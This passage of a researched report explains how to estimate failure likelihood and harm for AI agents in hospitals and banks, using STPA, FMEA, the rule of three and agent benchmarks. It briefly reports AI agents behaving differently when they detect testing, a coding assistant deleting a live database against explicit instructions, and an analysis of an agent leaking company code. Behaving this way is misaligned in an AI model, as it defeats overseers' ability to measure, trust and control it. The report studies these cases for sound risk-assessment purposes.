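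The Radiation Planning Assistant is software from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston that outlines organs and plans radiotherapy automatically. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier analyses of how it could fail. The first covered one treatment for cervical cancer and found 68 failure modes. The second covered the whole workflow and found 290, of which 126 were specific to automation. The greatest weaknesses in the second analysis were that people might approve a plan without reviewing it properly or skip a quality check. A simpler interface and more training lowered the risk priority numbers, but those are the analysts' own scores, not counts of errors in patients.

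Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits software whose steps come in a known order fairly well. An agent that chooses its own steps doesn't follow a fixed order, and a team that examines one step at a time can overlook harm that arises even when every step works.

### Working back from harm with STPA

One of the hospital's patients takes penicillin every day to prevent infections. Three weeks ago the patient had a severe reaction to a related antibiotic at another clinic, which recorded the allergy in its own system. The hospital imports outside records once a month. When the patient asks for more penicillin, the agent follows its instructions exactly. It reads the allergy list, finds nothing, checks for interactions and writes the renewal. The pharmacist looks at the same list and approves it. The import ran on schedule and the database returned what it held, so no part of the system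 has failed.

STPA is meant to find accidents like this one. It comes from work by Nancy Leveson at MIT, who argued in the early 2000s that safety depends on how the parts of a system control one another, and that an accident can happen even when no part is broken. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, meaning harm to anything that patients, staff or others value. At the hospital, these include a patient being injured or going without a necessary drug. The team then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. The queue could contain a renewal for a drug that is unsafe for the patient, or a renewal for a drug the patient needs could be missing. Because of the second hazard, the hospital can't make the agent safe simply by having it refuse more requests.

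The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure that shows who or what can act on each part of the system and what information they get back. A table can list the main parts.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Writes a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor | Patient record, interaction database, earlier notes |
| Pharmacist | Approves or deletes a renewal | Pharmacy queue, patient record |
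| IT staff | Set how often the hospital imports outside records | Error reports |

The table shows two problems. The agent and the pharmacist rely on the same patient record, so the pharmacist's review gives little protection against an error in it. The IT staff will not learn that a monthly import is too infrequent, because an import that runs on schedule produces no error report.

In the third step, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. For writing a renewal, the results might look like this.

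| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't act | It fails to renew a heart drug that the patient is about to run out of |
| The agent acts | It renews penicillin for a patient who has become allergic to it |
| The timing or order is wrong | It writes the renewal before the interaction check has finished |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because writing a renewal is a single act |

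In the last step, the team writes causal scenarios, also called loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. The agent might renew the penicillin because a tool returned the wrong patient's file, which is an ordinary fault, or because the allergy record has not yet been imported from another clinic's system. The team turns each scenario into a requirement. For example, the agent could be required to refer the patient to a doctor whenever the latest import is more than a day old, and a named manager could be made responsible for the import schedule.

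An FMEA team could also find the outdated record if someone thought of it, but the team would be looking for steps that go wrong, and none did here. An STPA team starts with the unsafe renewal and has to explain it, which leads more directly to the import schedule.

### What the methods have found, and the work they take

*Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025), from MIT, applies the method to electronic health records. The control structure runs from the patient up to software vendors and regulators. In one example, the record system's internal code for a drug changes, and the hospital's IT team doesn't update the rule that reminds doctors to order a lab test for patients who take it. Kim lists several causes that involve no technical fault, such as the team thinking another group has made the change, or management freezing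 all updates. When no reminder appears, staff may assume that the rule is working and no test is due. The hospital's agent could have the same problem, since its interaction check depends on drug codes. Kim gives only examples and doesn't report the number of hazards found or hours spent.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, including a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies and a text-to-image generator. The steps worked with a few adaptations. The researchers did the analyses themselves, so the study shows that STPA is usable for AI, but not that it finds more than another method would. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who use a diagnostic AI, and considers causes such as over-reliance and misleading explanations. These causes would also be relevant to the hospital's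 pharmacist.

Outside health care, Google uses STPA to prevent outages in its online services. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports increasing success in finding problems early enough to prevent an outage, though this is the company's own assessment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) demonstrates the method on a scenario from an earlier paper, in which an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company might leak the company's code. A company could use the causes identified in this analysis to look for gaps in its own argument that an agent is safe.

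The work grows quickly with the size of the system. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions (four per control action) and 320 causal scenarios (four per unsafe control action). Real analyses reach similar numbers. Hindmarsh and colleagues' review includes one by Pawlicki from 2016 that applied both FMEA and STPA to the same type of radiosurgery. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, eight of them above the team's cut-off. STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. The totals can't show which method is more thorough, because a single failure mode may correspond to several scenarios. In practice, though, the FMEA team had a ranked list, while STPA has no scores, so a team with 472 scenarios needs some other way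 to decide which to fix first.

Staff time is the main resource required. For *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a team of seven began the analysis before the clinic treated its first patient on the new machine and continued through the first year of treatments. That schedule let the team learn from experience, but a hospital that wants the results before deployment has to start much earlier or limit the scope.

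The remedies can also add to the workload. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that radiotherapy teams mostly recommended new procedures, extra checks and training, and seldom redesigned a process to remove the source of the error. An extra check would be a poor remedy at the example hospital, where the pharmacist has only 14 seconds for each renewal.

### AI models as assistants

A language model can draft a list of possible failures in minutes, which makes it attractive to a team without months to spare. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards from 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, for less than two dollars. The researchers then used it to merge the hazards into 50. They said they wouldn't have anticipated some of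 the hazards, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. They didn't compare the list with an expert's, so its gaps are unknown.

Most studies test whether a model's suggestions are correct, which is easier than finding out what it missed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a test in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o on an aircraft braking system. Reviewers judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 causal scenarios correct and useful. But the braking system came from a published STPA handbook that the model may have seen in training, and the reviewers marked generously. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and the reviewers accepted as correct and useful all 22 scenarios about hazards of that kind, including one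 about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data.

Nair and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the Radiation Planning Assistant. Team members used four models to look for failures missing from the experts' earlier lists. The models produced 190 candidates. The experts rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. Only three scored above the experts' cut-off of 125, and all three were about responsibility, such as a clinic where nobody is assigned to check the outlines. These finds are useful, and people who know a system well may overlook them because they assume a colleague does the check.

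The models were much worse at deciding which failures mattered. Their average risk priority number was 110, against 36 from the experts, and their rankings agreed with the experts' only slightly more than chance would predict (0.53, where 0.5 is chance). A hospital that let a model do the scoring would spend its time on the wrong failures. The study also did not test how many of the experts' 290 failure modes the models would have found by themselves.

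Newer models still fall short in judging risk, at least in the largest test so far. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from real car-safety projects in which a car accelerates unexpectedly. There are 3,000 cases, 1,000 of them for testing. The models had to describe the dangerous event, say who was at risk and rate the danger under the industry's safety standard. They nearly always identified the people at risk, but they did badly at reproducing the experts' chain of events, often because they left out details such as a slope or the distance to the next vehicle. The best score for reproducing the chain of events was 0.200 out of 1.

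The best score for the overall risk level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A simple program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Of the cases that experts had assigned a safety level, models rated 14.9% as needing none, and this dangerous error rose to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning. Two expert reviewers agreed on about 90% of the ratings, and a third settled the rest. The test covers a single kind of car malfunction, so models might do better on prescriptions, but a hospital would need evidence of that before trusting their ratings.

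The order in which people and models work may also affect the result. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from a model's draft will spend most of the available time checking it, and will find it harder to think of failures outside its categories. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort, but did not measure this. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This gives the argument some support, although the tasks were not safety analyses. The hospital's team can write its own list first and then ask a model what is missing, which takes little extra effort.

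### The problem of open-ended agents

There are good reasons to doubt that any method can list every way an agent can fail. Google engineers' slides for SREcon (2025), a conference on keeping online services running, do describe the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of the ways a system can suffer a loss. But Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that a list of failures is complete, since some are discovered only through incidents. Bellay and colleagues argue that engineers can check a predictable program by examining every situation and the action it leads to, but can't do this for an agent that plans with a generative model. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a similar case about robots, because analysts usually start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", and a robot that takes open-ended instructions from its users has no such list.

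The usual reply is to give the agent fewer things to do. The invented hospital's agent has two control actions, writing a renewal and referring a patient. Raeisdanaei and colleagues' arithmetic gives at most eight unsafe control actions and 32 causal scenarios for this agent. If the hospital also let it change doses, start new drugs and email patients, the maximums would rise to 20 and 80. The number of possible action sequences grows even faster. An agent with two actions has 16 possible four-step sequences (2⁴), and one with five actions has 625 (5⁴).

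The limit has to be in software that the model can't override, because the agent might misread an instruction not to change doses. Bellay and colleagues suggest making agents write their outputs in a restricted format that other programs can check. The hospital's queue could accept only a patient number and the number of an existing prescription, and copy the drug and dose from that prescription. The agent would then be unable to request a dose change, and the team could rule out every scenario that depends on one.

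This reply answers much of the objection. A team can list everything a restricted agent can do, and STPA then requires the team to consider when each action would be unsafe. The team can't list every reason the agent might act at the wrong moment, because the reasons depend on patients' messages, the state of their records and the model's behaviour. The penicillin renewal passes every restriction on the queue because it is an existing prescription at the original dose. To prevent it, the hospital needs a rule about the age of the allergy record, and somebody has to think of that rule.

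## Estimating how often an agent will fail

Once the hospital knows how its agent could fail, it needs to estimate how often each failure will happen. It can test the agent before deployment, run it beside staff who still do the work, count past incidents, or ask experts. Tests and trial runs give good estimates for common errors. The most serious failures are usually too rare to appear in either, so estimates for them depend more on incidents elsewhere and on expert judgement.

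### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent handles 3,000 requests, typical of those the hospital receives, without a serious error, meaning one that could injure a patient. (The hospital's numbers are still illustrative.) It could still make a serious error on a later request. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article in the *BMJ*, gave surgeons a similar warning. Some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications, but a complication missing from one series can happen in the next.

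The hospital can, however, work out how high the error rate could plausibly be. If the agent makes a serious error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke, the hospital solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n clean cases. For 3,000 clean cases the bound is 0.1%, or up to two serious errors a day at 2,000 renewals a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, or one serious error every 50 days, the hospital would need about 300,000 clean cases. If it found one error, it would need about 474,000 cases in total.

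The Utah pilots are far smaller. Counting each patient as one case, if Doctronic made no errors with its first 250 patients, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.2%. If Nolla Health made none with its first 600, the bound would be 0.5%. Reviews of this size can reveal that an agent is often wrong, but they can't show that serious errors are rare.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Suppose the hospital tests the agent on 3,000 ordinary renewals and 300 renewals for patients with kidney disease, and finds no errors. The upper bounds on the error rate are 0.1% and 1%. The bound for kidney patients is ten times higher only because the hospital tested fewer of them, so it isn't evidence that they face more risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds may backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends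 using all the available information and reporting the full uncertainty. The hospital could report its best estimate with the bound.

### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, so testers running ten copies day and night would wait about 114,000 years to see one failure.

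Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut, in which testers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. An observer who knows nothing else about a system should give it an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. More generally, after n clean cases, the chance that the next m will also be clean is n/(n + m). For the hospital's agent, this gives:

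| Clean cases so far | Chance of no serious error in the next day | Chance of none in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 300,000 | 99.3% | 29% |

Other evidence can improve these odds. Suppose the hospital judges that the agent's record at other hospitals is worth 7,000 clean cases of its own. Adding these to its own 3,000 raises the chance of a clean next day from 60% to 83% (10,000/12,000). But the 7,000 is a judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. By their formula, even if all ten of a supplier's earlier products met their reliability targets, the chance that the next one will is only 11/12, or about 92%.

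Despite these results, testing may still be practical for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day meets even the one-in-a-billion target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They considered this optimistic, partly because someone also has to decide whether each answer is correct. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and an organisation that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

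The hospital's target of one in 100,000 is modest by comparison. If each test takes the agent 30 seconds and the hospital runs 100 copies at once, 300,000 cases take 25 hours. But a pharmacist who spent five minutes judging each result would need 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Software can do some of the checks, such as whether the dose matches the old prescription. For errors that only a pharmacist can recognise, the time needed for checking limits how low a failure rate the hospital can demonstrate.

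Some failures, such as a faulty update, don't depend on the number of renewals. The hospital would need about 600 years without a faulty update to support the assumed yearly chance of 1 in 200 by observation alone.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most published tests give an agent's average success rate, often from one attempt at each task. An agent with a 90% success rate might have a 90% chance of succeeding on each task, in which case it would succeed four times in a row on only about 66% of them (0.9⁴). Or it might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, in which case it would succeed four times in a row on 90%. The second kind of agent is easier to manage, because a hospital, for example, can learn which requests the agent gets wrong and send them to a doctor.

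Researchers write the chance of succeeding on all k attempts as pass^k. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. An operator should check which one a supplier is quoting. Pass@4 may matter to a programmer who can pick the best of four drafts, but it doesn't suit an agent that renews prescriptions, because it can't make several attempts at a patient's renewal and keep the best one.

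Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of 165 tasks required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and another set of 26 simulated an airline's customer service. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is:

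consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, but so does one that fails all five, so the score is only meaningful alongside the success rate. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Consistency was low for all the models. A broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and the models' knowledge of their own limits, improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

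The researchers also made tools fail at random and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the wording changed. The hospital should therefore test each kind of request in several wordings, including the vague ones that patients use.

If an agent could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, it could refer them to a doctor. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each task, and found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. But a model's confidence can match its success rate perfectly without showing which cases to check. If it reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, the hospital can't tell which 10% are wrong. On the general tasks, recent models were not noticeably better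 than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, so other agents could do better or worse. It also relies on an AI model to judge rule-breaking. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, and the newest models broke the fewest rules.

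### Errors over many steps

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability s, and any error makes the task fail, the chance of completing an n-step task is sⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.95% of steps right.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If checks along the way caught half the errors in time, the 82% would rise to about 90%. Errors may also cluster. An agent that opens the wrong patient's file at step 3 may also get the next 17 steps wrong, but those 18 errors cause only one failed renewal. When errors cluster, fewer tasks fail than the formula predicts.

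Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, describe how a small early mistake can grow over a long task without the user noticing, but they don't measure how often this happens. The formula is useful for a rough warning before a test. For the estimate itself, the hospital should count failures over whole renewals, because the per-step rate leaves out both the corrections and the clustering. (Errors that pass from one agent to another need a separate analysis.)

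### Results on banking tasks

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a hard public test of customer service in banking, shows how often agents fail and how quickly the results go out of date. It uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents about its products and rules. In 97 tasks, an AI model plays a customer who wants, for example, to replace a card or dispute a payment. The agent must find the relevant rules, discover which tools it may use and leave the bank's database in the correct state. On average, a task requires about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

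In March 2026, the best agent succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks at the first attempt. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, so that they didn't have to search, the best still failed about 60% of the time. Some agents guessed what a customer meant without asking. Others believed a customer who said a dispute had been approved, although the bank's system showed it was still under review.

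Newer models have scored higher than these results. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company that developed the test, reports better scores for GPT-5.5 with a free choice of search methods. The *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now has the highest scores, with three models above 50%.

| Model and conditions | Succeeds on one attempt | Succeeds on all four | Reported by |
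|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching files with typed commands | 25.5% | 9.3% | Shi and colleagues; Sierra for all four |
| GPT-5.2, searching by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% | Shi and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, choosing its own search method | 37.4% | 20.6% | Sierra |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not given | Artificial Analysis |

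The best single-attempt score has doubled since March, though the test conditions were not identical. The best model still fails on nearly half the tasks, and a bank can't tell how consistent it is without a figure for repeated attempts.

GPT-5.2 handled some tasks dependably and failed on others nearly every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, a 25% success rate would have produced four successes in a row only 0.4% of the time, but the actual figures were 9.3% and 13.4%. A bank could test an agent repeatedly on the bank's own tasks to find out which kinds it handles dependably, and allow it to do only those.

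These percentages don't estimate how often a particular bank's agent will fail. The tasks are difficult by design, and Sierra notes that leading models routinely score above 80% on its older airline, retail and telecom tests. An agent that only corrects addresses on payments, like BNY's, has a much easier job. To estimate its error rate, BNY has to test it on BNY's own payments.

### Why live results may be worse

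A test measures the error rate only on its own cases, which may be easier than real ones. Suppose the hospital's agent makes serious errors in 0.05% of simple renewals and 2% of renewals for patients with complicated histories. If complicated patients make up 1% of the test but 10% of real requests, the measured rate will be about 0.07%, while the real rate will be about 0.25%. The hospital would expect 1.4 serious errors a day and get almost five. It can avoid this underestimate by measuring the rate separately for each kind of patient and weighting the results by each kind's share of real requests.

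Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. Its reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into one for another. The hospital therefore can't adopt a rate from a clinic with younger patients and better records.

The test itself may be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Models can also see the answers in advance. In December 2025, the maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard withdrew one agent's results because the examples it worked from included cases from the test.

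An update that repairs one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Strictly, the hospital's count of clean cases therefore returns to zero with every new version of the model. If the supplier updates the model monthly, the hospital sees about 60,000 renewals per version, and even a month without a failure can't support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 20,000. Repeating the old tests after each update will reveal some new faults, but the hospital can combine the versions' records only if it assumes that the versions are similar.

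A measured failure rate is almost meaningless when attackers choose the inputs. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent renew a prescription for the wrong person. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but someone who discovered it could use it every time. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their measurements. The hospital should estimate separately how often someone will try to manipulate the agent and how often those attempts will work. It should also pay skilled testers to attack the agent.

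Finally, an agent may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with patients. A larger test doesn't solve this, since 300,000 cases without a failure are as misleading as 3,000 if the agent was unusually careful in all of them. It helps to make the test indistinguishable from real work by using real requests and real records.

### Running the agent beside staff

In a trial run at a hospital, the agent receives live requests and proposes an action for each, but staff make their own decisions and only theirs take effect. The cases are representative because they are the hospital's actual work. Staff must decide before they see the agent's proposal, or they may agree with it without judging the case themselves.

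Suppose the hospital does this for 30 days, and the agent and the pharmacists disagree on 4% of renewals, or 80 a day. A senior pharmacist who spends five minutes on each can settle each day's disagreements in under seven hours. The hospital can't count all 80 as the agent's errors, since sometimes the pharmacist will be wrong and sometimes both answers will be acceptable. Similarly, the 91% agreement between Doctronic's agent and its physicians doesn't measure the agent's accuracy.

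The trial also shows how often the pharmacists make mistakes. One serious error by the agent in 2,000 renewals looks less worrying if the pharmacists make two in the same number.

The agent and the pharmacist can also agree and both be wrong. In the penicillin case, they would agree every day of the trial because both read the same outdated allergy list. The senior pharmacist should check a random sample of the cases on which they agree, using information from outside the hospital's record, such as a call to the patient. At 100 cases a day, the sample would reach 3,000 in 30 days. If it contained no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate among cases where they agree would be 0.1%.

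A trial run in which the agent's renewals never reach the queue can't show what happens when the queue rejects one. It also can't show how carefully the pharmacists will check once the agent does most of the work, because during the trial they do all of it themselves. To measure that, the hospital needs to plant known errors in the queue after deployment, as an agency can to test its officials.

### What incident records leave out

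Public incidents prove that a failure can happen. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. But an incident only becomes a rate when someone divides by the number of chances it had to occur:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ number of tasks

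Suppose a public database lists 12 cases in which an agent renewed a prescription for a dangerous drug. If agents handled a million renewals in the period it covers, the rate is 1.2 per 100,000, but if they handled 100 million, it is 0.012. Companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents perform, so readers can't tell from the database alone whether a failure is common or rare. A rising number of entries may mean only that more hospitals use agents.

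The numerator is also unreliable. A hospital may miss an error, blame the pharmacist for it or prefer not to report it, while a dramatic failure may appear several times under different names. If staff report only one in ten errors, the true rate is ten times the recorded rate. The hospital can estimate how many errors go unreported by checking a random sample of renewals in full and comparing the errors it finds with those staff reported.

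Other fields have overcome these problems, but slowly. As Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025), medicine took over a century to develop the shared definitions, diagnostic tests and reporting systems it uses to count harm from drugs. AI incidents have no equivalent yet. Two hospitals might disagree on whether a wrong prescription renewal that a pharmacist deleted counts as an incident.

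The hospital's own log is better because it can record every renewal as well as every error. It should note the model version, the type of patient and whether the pharmacist caught the mistake. Caught errors are far more common than injuries, so the hospital can use them to estimate the agent's error rate early and keep updating the estimate once the agent is live.

### Asking experts

For a failure with no record, such as the faulty update, the hospital has to rely on expert judgement. An informal meeting is a poor way to collect it because people tend to follow the most senior or confident speaker. In structured elicitation, each expert answers the same precisely worded question alone and gives a range as well as a best estimate. The experts then compare reasons and may revise their answers privately.

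Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a faulty update at 1 in 50, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 115, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest estimate, is about 1 in 215. Neither is the correct answer. Because using the geometric mean nearly halves the estimate, the hospital should choose between them before it sees the experts' numbers, and report the range of estimates as well.

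Experts tend to be too sure of themselves. Psychologists have repeatedly found that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the true value falls outside far more often than one time in ten. Roger Cooke's classical model, an established method for gathering expert estimates, tests for this. Experts first answer questions in their field to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. An expert whose 90% ranges contain 18 of 20 true values is well calibrated, while one whose ranges contain only 12 is overconfident. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow.

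The hospital could ask its experts how many supplier updates caused an outage last year, or how often the interaction database failed. If their answers were accurate, the hospital would have some reason to trust their estimates about future updates. It would have less reason to trust their estimates about a failure unlike any they have seen.

### Scenarios for events that have never happened

Experts can't estimate how likely a failure is if nobody has thought of it, and studying only past incidents won't reveal it. For catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write a detailed scenario and a separate group, experienced in pricing insurance, estimate its probability over a given period and the loss it would cause. The organisers would add these estimates to those for events that have already happened, publish the result and commission the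 next scenario.

The idea comes from a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario gives the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb explodes, the amount of radioactive material in it and the wind direction, so that the estimators have something definite to work with. Keeping the scenario writers and the estimators separate matters because people who have just described a disaster vividly may find it too easy to believe, while an outsider can give it a low probability.

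The hospital could use a smaller version. Its team writes a scenario in which an update changes the drug codes on a Saturday, the interaction check returns blanks, and nobody notices until Sunday. Outside specialists then break the event into parts and estimate each one. They expect 12 updates a year. They think 1 in 50 will change the codes, the hospital's tests will miss 1 in 10 of those changes, and staff will fail to notice 1 in 5 of the missed changes within a day.

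12 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.0048, or about 1 in 200 a year

Each fraction must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Staff who trust the tests, for instance, may be slower to notice a fault that the tests missed. Small errors also multiply. If the true fractions are all twice as high, the answer becomes 1 in 26, and if they are all half as high, it becomes about 1 in 1,700. A team that picks a cautious value for each part will get a far more pessimistic estimate than it intended. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the same warning about combining several rule-of-three bounds.

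Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model but have not tested its accuracy. In the model, an analyst who relies on history underestimates the total risk, because some imaginable disasters have not happened yet. But estimates for those disasters cannot be checked against outcomes. The researchers also find that if the estimators are as alarmed as the writers, the process can exaggerate a danger enough to make a regulator ban a technology without good reason. The hospital would face the same problem on a smaller scale, so it should choose estimators who have nothing to gain from either answer and test them first on questions with known answers.

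## Estimating how much harm a failure would do

The hospital can use the likelihood estimates to predict how often its agent will make a serious error, but not how many patients will get hurt. To estimate severity, it first has to decide what counts as harm, and operators in the four areas count different things.

| Area | Typical harm | Natural measure |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | A patient is injured or dies | Number of patients, and how badly and for how long each suffers |
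| Finance | Customers or the firm lose money, or nobody can make payments | Money lost, hours of disruption |
| Government | Someone wrongly loses a benefit or receives a false debt | People affected, amount, weeks until correction |
| Infrastructure | Homes lose power or water | People affected multiplied by hours without service |

An operator can compare these harms by converting them all into money. If it valued a death at $10 million, for example, a trading loss of $460 million would count as much as 46 deaths, and an error that took $200 from each of 50,000 benefit claimants would count as much as one death. This may help the operator divide a safety budget, but the totals don't show who bears the harm or whether anyone can undo it. A bank's shareholders can absorb a loss that would ruin a claimant. It is safer to estimate each harm in its own unit and convert to money, if at all, only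 when leaders are deciding whether to accept the total risk.

### The chance that an error injures someone

Makers of medical devices split the path from failure to injury into two parts. Their international standard, ISO 14971, is ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). In it, a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm. P₁ is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that it then causes harm:

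chance of harm = P₁ × P₂

ISO leaves analysts to decide where the hazardous situation begins. With a high-voltage terminal, it could begin when someone leaves the cover off or when someone touches the metal. At the invented hospital, a sensible starting point is the moment a patient receives the wrong drug, because the pharmacist can no longer stop the error. Every check before that moment affects P₁, while the drug, the patient's health and how soon anyone notices the error affect P₂.

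Suppose the agent makes one serious error in every 2,000 renewals, the pharmacist catches 80% of these errors, and 5% of the errors the pharmacist misses injure a patient. All three figures are illustrative.

P₁ = 1/2,000 × 0.2 = 1 in 10,000 renewals

P₂ = 0.05 = 1 in 20

chance of injury = 1 in 200,000 renewals

At 2,000 renewals a day, that means one injury every 100 days, or between three and four a year.

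Testing the agent can't reveal P₂, so the hospital has to estimate it from records of patients who took a wrong drug or by asking clinicians. An average may also hide which errors cause the most harm. Among 100 uncorrected errors, 90 might involve mild drugs and injure 1% of patients, while ten involve blood thinners and injure 41%. The average is still 5%, but the ten blood-thinner errors cause 82% of the injuries. The hospital could prevent most of the harm by sending every request for a blood thinner to a doctor.

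ISO doesn't require manufacturers to split the probability, and a single estimate is enough if they have good data on injuries. It also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. ISO added guidance on machine learning in June 2026, but its *Medical devices* (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The hospital can still use the two-part calculation, but it has no official guidance on applying it to an agent like its own.

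### Severity classes in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the product. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the manufacturer passes its risk assessment to the health organisation, which considers how its own set-up changes the risks.

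Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls and the remaining risk. The log supports a clinical safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe to release.

A safety case in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses five severity classes. This is a simplified version:

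| Class | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury, quick recovery | – |
| Significant | Minor injury, slow recovery | Minor injury, quick recovery |
| Considerable | Severe injury, quick recovery | Minor injury, slow recovery |
| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Severe injury, quick recovery |
| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |

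The full version also includes psychological harm and puts severe trauma in the same class as a severe injury with a quick recovery. Assessors combine the class with one of five likelihood levels to get a risk rating from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A rating of 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical.

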